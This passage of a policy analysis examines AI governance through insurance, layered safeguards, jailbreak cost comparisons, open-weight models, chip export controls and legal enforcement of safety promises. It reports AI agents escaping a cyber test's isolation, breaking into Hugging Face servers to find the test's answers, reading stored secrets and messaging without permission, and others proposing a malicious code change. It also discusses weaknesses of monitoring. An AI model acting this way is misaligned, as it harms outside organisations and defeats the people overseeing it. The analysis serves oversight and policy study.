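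Businesses that want cover for AI have to look to specialists. Rosanes found no replacement for the excluded cover among "admitted" products, meaning those from insurers that a US state has licensed. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI tools perform badly. Specialist policies mostly cover businesses against failures of the AI products they use, a kind of harm that markets already price fairly well.

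The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to try to connect insurance with a safety standard. The standard is for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and it covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To get a certificate, a vendor has to pass an independent audit and technical tests. Insurers can use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price, and businesses can ask for the certificate before they buy an agent.

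A certificate like this could help buyers recognise a careful vendor. The start-up has mixed incentives. Failures of certified agents would damage its insurance business, but a standard that few vendors could pass would bring in little revenue. AIUC-1 addresses some harm to outsiders, including the use of an agent for cyberattacks. But it certifies agents that vendors sell to businesses, so it gives an insurer no influence over a model that a frontier developer keeps for its own use, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

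## Can technical safeguards do the work of rules?

Only the developer can build safeguards into a model, though customers and insurers can ask for them. The developer also decides which models get them and when to switch them off, so technical design constrains users and models far more than it constrains the company. In two serious failures in 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Elon Musk's xAI, known safeguards could have reduced the harm, but neither company was using them.

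### The main layers

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard because each one sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped produce, describes the main kinds and their weaknesses.

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones | Attackers keep finding new disguises |
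| Filters | Separate software checks the user's request, the model's answer or both | They need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them |
| Account checks and staged access | The developer bans abusive users and gives risky abilities to approved users first | Some misuse is hard to detect, and bans can hinder honest safety research |
| Isolation, or "sandboxing" | Keeps a model away from outside systems, especially during tests | A model that has to act on real systems can't do its job in isolation |
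| Monitoring | People or other AI systems review what a model does and the reasoning it writes down | The written reasoning can be misleading, and someone has to respond to the alarm |

Developers add account checks to the other layers because attackers can keep trying. Suppose refusal training, a request filter and an answer filter each stop 90 per cent of harmful attempts and fail independently. One attempt in 1,000 then succeeds, so an attacker who can try 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 2 per cent, as long as the attacker can't open another one. Real layers are weaker than this, because a disguise that gets a request past one of them may get it past the others too.

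### How well do safeguards work?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having experts pose as attackers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a "universal jailbreak" for every system tested, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests.

The effort needed to break safeguards varied widely. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. A system released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new technique. Biology is one of the best-defended subjects, though. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives a figure of five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content.

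AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into their defences.

The non-profit FAR.AI compared four named models in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker with little expertise would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A technique counted as universal only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

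| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all subjects, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Even the two strongest models could be jailbroken. Penligent, a security company, reports that according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI's automated attacker was cheaper and less skilled than AISI's experts. Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks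 differ in severity and that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini.

Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by the choice of test. FAR.AI found that other developers were already using defences against every kind of attack that worked, and it concluded that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, yet their levels of protection were very different. An attacker blocked by Anthropic or OpenAI can try Grok next, so the public's protection depends heavily on the least careful developer.

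Outsiders also have trouble learning which safeguards each company uses. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that there is limited evidence of how well these work in everyday use.

### Why open-weight models weaken this constraint

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every user in June 2026 after a directive from the Commerce Department. It could not have done this with an open-weight model, because anyone who had downloaded a copy could have kept using it.

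AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can't apply monitoring, filters and bans to every copy once a model's parameters are public. Refusal training remains, but users can often undo it. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

This matters more because leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The stronger, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before it. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a similar gap in general ability, rating GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

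The gap could widen again. Two closed models made unusually large advances in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. But if the gap stays at a few months, safeguards on the best closed models mainly delay misuse. The delay is useful because defenders with access to those models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

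Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, although it may also remove useful knowledge. Developers have to do this before release. Any rule meant to prevent misuse of open-weight models would also have to apply before release, because afterwards a law can punish people who misuse a model but can't restore its safeguards.

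### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered accounts on other services and part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

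OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, running the test without the filters that protect its public products. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first account that it wanted to measure the models' full cyber abilities. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

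The lack of monitoring is harder to defend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, acknowledged that the company's software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. Unlike filters, software that only watches and alerts staff would not have distorted the measurement. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is for the August version of the system, so the version available in July might have done less well.

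Better alerts might not have been enough, because OpenAI had already missed or misjudged several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents | Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop |
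| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | Security staff made repairs, and cyber testing resumed |
| 11–12 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | None; the tests continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own tests |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests |
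| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its models | It told Hugging Face and the public |

This was above all a failure of governance. The people who saw the first signs and those who could have acted on them did not share what they knew, and those who received the June alert let the test continue. Two employees had also warned executives by email that monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI points out that it had tested the isolation beforehand and that the models exploited previously unknown flaws. But the test measured how well the models could exploit flaws, so the company had a particular reason to watch for an escape.

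OpenAI's remedies are also largely organisational. It has set clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI when its own tests went wrong. Its staff found 19 cases of agents exceeding their limits, spread across 10 of 122 test runs. In one, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real public software project. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a malicious proposal on a public website is easier to recognise than the activity OpenAI's staff saw in June. But AISI's experience shows that even a government body specialising in AI safety needs someone ready to stop a test.

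### Who found the breach and who disclosed it

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security data. It told the public and the police on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI wrote five days later that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of OpenAI's network, but the company's August timeline dates the alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

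OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of finding the connection and later published a detailed technical report. Without the disclosure, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to identify the source. Disclosure worked reasonably well here once OpenAI understood what had happened, but it depended on the company's willingness to come forward.

The investigation also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. It wrote that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Staged access is one solution, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider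 use of its models.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

The second failure involved a product already in public use. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make images of real people undressed, and there were reports of sexualised images of children. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites researchers who claimed that users were making up to 6,700 images of undressed people an hour. The surge reportedly came after xAI introduced a "spicy mode".

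Computer Weekly describes an AI Forensics study of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The study found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. "Minimal attire" covers much more than illegal imagery, so the study supports the claim that sexualised images were common but can't show how many broke the law.

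Competing image generators had safeguards against this kind of use, but according to Taylor Wessing, Grok's appears to have had none. Most of the people in the pictures were not customers, so customers had little reason to press for a fix.

Regulators acted before X announced safeguards for Grok. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. It opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. On 15 January it noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a law firm's analysis, also places X's announcement after the start of a similar inquiry in California.

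The sequence doesn't prove that Ofcom caused the change, because the British government and campaigners were criticising X at the same time. But X had strong legal reasons to act. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have a site blocked in Britain. X announced its measures within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, whereas Ofcom was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

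The terms of X's promise also suggest that law mattered. SecurityBrief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. Frontier developers generally apply the same safety policies in every country, but this case, as reported, shows that a company can satisfy one country's regulator and leave people elsewhere without the same protection.

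Ofcom could act more easily because the images appeared on a social network. It investigated X first and was still assessing whether xAI, as Grok's provider, might also have broken the act. In February Ofcom set out the limits on how the act applies to AI chatbots, so it might have found it harder to take action against the same image tool on a separate website.

### When can a safeguard replace a rule?

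A safeguard can replace a rule about what users may do. If someone asks a well-defended model for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, a law against asking would add little. But this works only if the developer keeps the safeguard on and the user has no easy alternative. FAR.AI's results indicate that users did have an easy alternative in July 2026, even among closed models.

Technical safeguards are a poor replacement for rules about what developers may do, because developers control the safeguards. OpenAI already had monitoring software before the breach. It needed a rule requiring the software to run during dangerous tests and someone to act on the alerts. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

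In other cases a safeguard makes an existing rule enforceable. Sharing intimate images without consent was already illegal in Britain, but the authorities could hardly pursue every user of a tool that was producing thousands of images an hour. A filter can stop the tool from making most of these images, and the law provides the reason to install one.

Incident-reporting laws also depend on monitoring, because a reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't know about the incident. OpenAI's alert came eight days after its models first entered Hugging Face's servers, and the company needed another day to make the connection.

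### Who can check that safeguards are in place?

Anyone with an account can test some of a public model's safeguards by trying to get past them. This let FAR.AI compare four competitors without relying on their own descriptions. Outsiders can't test a developer's internal safeguards this way, because they can't see whether a test is properly isolated, whether the monitors are running or who has decided to ignore an alert.

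They usually need an invitation to do that. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited three researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour. They report that they spent six days at the company and took no payment. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They could explain a good deal about the models, but they largely left out the period in May and June when staff missed the early warnings.

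State officials have more power to investigate those decisions. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would not choose to show a visitor, but it usually comes after the harm. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a missing monitor during a test, if they have access to internal research as well as finished models.

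Even an inspector with full access may find monitoring less informative in future. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Much current monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, so an inspector could confirm that the monitoring software is running and still not know how much it misses. Controls built into chips could give outsiders a check that the developer can't simply switch off, though they would reveal more about how much computing a developer does than about its models' goals.

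## What do controls on chips and computing power constrain?

Governments can control the chips that train and run AI models more easily than the models themselves, because chips are physical goods that officials can count and very few companies make the best ones. US controls have left Chinese developers with much less computing power than American ones, but have had almost no effect on how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google test and release their models.

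Anyone can copy a model's parameters in hours, but a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips needs a seller, a building and a large power supply. Before the controls, Nvidia chips made up about 90 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

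Governments use compute in three ways.

| Tool | What the law requires | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries or customers | Foreign buyers, above all Chinese ones |
| Compute thresholds | A developer has extra duties if training its model took more than a set number of operations | Developers that sell in California, New York or the EU |
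| Location checks (proposed) | Someone must be able to verify where an exported chip is | Foreign data centres and resellers |

In all three cases law acts through hardware, so their success would be evidence that law and technical design are complements. The market on its own would have worked against export controls, because Nvidia had a large and profitable business in China. The company designed a weaker chip for Chinese customers, the H20, only because American rules barred it from selling them stronger ones.

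### The arithmetic of a threshold

Training compute, measured in operations, is roughly 6 × the model's parameters × the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those "active" ones.

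Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the EU's extra duties apply, but below California's threshold of 10^26, so SB 53 doesn't cover the model.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold each year.

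| When a developer trains an equally capable model | Operations needed | Over the EU line? | Over California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| In one year | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| In two years | 0.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

The model drops below the EU threshold after about 22 months, although it is as capable as before. A fixed threshold can still catch the newest frontier models, because their developers keep spending more, but it gradually stops covering the companies behind them. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold.

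Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, makes training compute harder to count. Suppose the developer in the example has its model generate 15 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on them all. By the same formula, the extra training takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, or another 0.9 × 10^25. If those operations count too, the total is 10.8 × 10^25 and SB 53 applies. The statute does count reinforcement learning, but a developer this close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to argue that generating text isn't training.

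Training compute totals don't include compute used after training. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 100, each answer takes about 100 times as much compute and may be much better, but the training total stays the same. Bengio and colleagues count this among the techniques that increasingly drive improvements, but they also found that more compute in initial training still helps. Training compute is therefore a worse measure of what a model can do than it used to be, but it remains a useful first test of which models deserve attention.

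### Four years of export rules

The United States began restricting exports of all advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says one aim was to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe how the rules have since changed direction several times.

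| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, from the following month | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing tiers and controls on some model weights | None in practice: the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
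| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself | Looser on the American side |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the stronger H200, instead of presumed refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips used in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The January 2026 change covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they are already on sale in the United States, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

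For years, the largest legal gap was chip rental. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. But the same company could generally rent those chips from a Malaysian data centre that owned them. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that BIS needs clearer authority from Congress to restrict such rentals. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House passed a bill in 2024 to provide that authority, but the bill stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026.

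In November BIS issued a rule without waiting for Congress. The rule still regulates chips rather than the rental of computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence.

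"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate in training, 760 chips would need just over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold and seven and a half years to train the model in the example above. The limit allows ordinary business use but rules out frontier training in a single data centre or in several that work as one.

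The rule also requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who indirectly owns them, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A Chinese developer could still try to rent through a shell company, or rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so there is no evidence yet of how well these checks work.

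### How many chips get through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and roughly what xAI had at the time.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported missing outside China in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total had been detected. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, and added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. This gave 700,000. Epoch's final figure combines the two estimates.

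The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both rest on thin evidence. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the allegedly missing chips on Epoch's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The other relies on press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could later count at its sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The result also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that goes undetected, which is largely a guess.

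Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. The security think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. These studies are not fully independent, because Epoch based part of its grey-market model on the CNAS work. Trade data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

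### How much compute do Chinese developers have?

The answer depends on whether one counts smuggled and rented chips.

| Estimate | What it includes | Chinese share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Leading chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including those China makes | About 10% (US: 72%) |
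| ChinaTalk | Chinese-made, imported, smuggled and remotely rented chips | About 14% |

Epoch AI found that the share in the first row has fallen over time. The last row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (between 1.8 and 4.8 million), against a world total of about 20 million. Even on this broad count, all Chinese developers together have much less compute than American companies.

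China's own chips don't yet close the gap. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank that presents the controls as a success, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment may therefore matter more in the long run than those on finished chips, which smugglers can carry across a border.

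### Did the controls slow Chinese AI or spur it on?

On Epoch AI's index of general ability, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Stanford's AI Index suggests a much smaller gap. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

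The two findings are compatible because one measures time and the other scores. A lead of several months can look tiny if many developers' models have similar scores.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, but an outside index also ranked Kimi-K3 third, behind those two models, which had both come out within the previous six weeks. Such comparisons soon go out of date. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September.

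The main evidence that the controls worked concerns hardware. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute fell while the controls were in force, and Huawei can't make enough chips to replace those the companies would otherwise have bought. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's chips are split among many developers and have a high defect rate, which makes large training runs harder.

The counterargument is that Chinese engineers found ways around the limits and that the controls guaranteed Huawei a market. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that American officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too much on limiting how fast chips exchange data, a limit manufacturers could evade by selling chips with adjustable speeds. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, well ahead of the 14/16-nanometre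 level at which the controls were meant to hold China. After Washington again allowed H20 exports to China, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, which suggests that it now prefers to build its own supply.

The gap between American and Chinese models is poor evidence for either side, as a rough calculation shows. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should reach the same level about 25 months later. The actual average is seven months. Chinese developers may concentrate their chips on a few training runs, learn from published research or train on the answers of American models. Each of these would shrink the gap even if the controls had restricted compute.

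The controls clearly reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, but their effect on the best Chinese models was probably smaller. Nobody can measure how good those models would have been if China had kept its access to chips. Chinese developers might have become more efficient anyway, since American developers with plenty of chips did.

### Can a chip show where it is?

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. It allows inspections, statements from the companies involved, or signals from the chip.

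Timed signals can check a chip's location because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in southern Malaysia could easily answer a server in Singapore that fast, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, as long as the chip protects the secret key that proves its identity.

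In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was feasible. Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. If his account is right, Nvidia had a feasible safeguard but little commercial reason to promote it, since it earns money on a chip wherever the chip ends up.

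The bill could also produce weak checks. The Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of signals, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a non-lawyer that quotes the March text. A data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can make sure the right chips are on site. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". In November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

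### Whom do the controls bind?

An American company that trains a frontier model in Texas needs no export licence for its chips, and it could skip every safety test without violating the chip controls. The proposed location checks would apply only to exported chips, but 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States. The November rule added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters.

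The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights would have affected developers a little more directly. BIS never enforced these controls and formally removed them in November. The Commerce Department used export powers against Anthropic's models in June, but that order governed who could use a finished model and did not depend on chips or compute.

Of these controls, only the compute thresholds apply to American developers' safety practices, and they determine only which companies have duties under the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If a statute requires only a published framework, even a perfect measure of compute would get the public nothing more.

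The November rule requires data centres to find out who owns a customer, but not how the customer tests its models. A government could in principle go further and require them to report any customer's very large training run, whatever the customer's nationality. Those reports would still miss a developer like Google, which trains models in its own data centres, unless owners also had to report their own runs.

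The controls don't make Chinese developers more careful either. They restrict a cautious Chinese laboratory as much as a reckless one, and a developer can't gain access to chips by testing its models better.

### Do the controls ease the race or intensify it?

The slowdown Dario Amodei proposed depends on America's lead over China. If the controls lengthen that lead, they create time for safety work. But the lead averages seven months, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. An American pause that long would probably use up the whole lead, unless the controls start to affect Chinese models more than they have so far.

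A lead also helps only if the companies holding it slow down. The controls do nothing to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another, since all three keep their access to chips.

Beijing's reactions give some support to the claim that the controls intensify the race. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the November rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A government that believes its rival wants to cripple its AI industry has more reason to pay for domestic chips and less reason to trust an offer of mutual restraint. That trust matters because the last step of Amodei's plan is an agreement with China. However, China already regarded AI as central to military and economic power before October 2022, so it would probably have raced without the controls too.

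The controls therefore seem more likely to ease the race between the two countries briefly than to end it, and they do little about the race among American companies. They would be more useful for safety if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits on dangerous training that both sides could verify. Location checks would not be enough to verify those limits, because they can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is being used to train.

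## When does law give private promises force?

The public can't normally sue a developer just for breaking a voluntary commitment, because the commitment isn't a contract. But the law can apply to a broken promise in four other ways.

| Route | What someone has to show | Who can act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The promise misled customers about something that mattered to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | A vague promise is hard to break |
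| Statute | The company didn't follow the safety framework that the law made it publish | California's attorney general; the European Commission for the EU's own duties | The company writes the framework |
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care and so caused harm | The person harmed | The harm has to happen first |
| Contract | The company broke a term that refers to a standard | The other party to the contract | Outsiders usually can't enforce it |

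### Broken promises as deception

American law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a developer tells customers that it monitors every test of its most dangerous models but leaves the monitoring off, the FTC could treat that statement as deceptive even though no statute requires monitoring. The FTC could do little about a company that says only that it "may consider" a pause and then never pauses.

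The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The penalty was large, but it came eight years after the settlement, which is slow for an industry that replaces its best models every few months.

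The FTC is investigating the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in an inquiry that began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the subpoenas went out on 14 October and run to more than 50 pages each. They ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and for marketing materials, which would let the agency compare what each company told customers with what it did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

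The inquiry may not lead to any charges, partly because most of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into were not customers who had relied on a promise. The FTC could instead argue that the companies' conduct was unfair, which doesn't require a promise but does require a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

The White House Accord may have more legal force than its signatories intended. When President Trump announced it, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. Duball points out that he did not mention the FTC. But a company that advertises its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it could still face a deception case.

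States have similar laws and have already sued. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection act, seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models after that request and would not resume without further safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff and from the Hugging Face investigation.

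### Statutes that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 comes close to making safety frameworks legally binding. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and avoid materially false statements about whether it is doing so. But it can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

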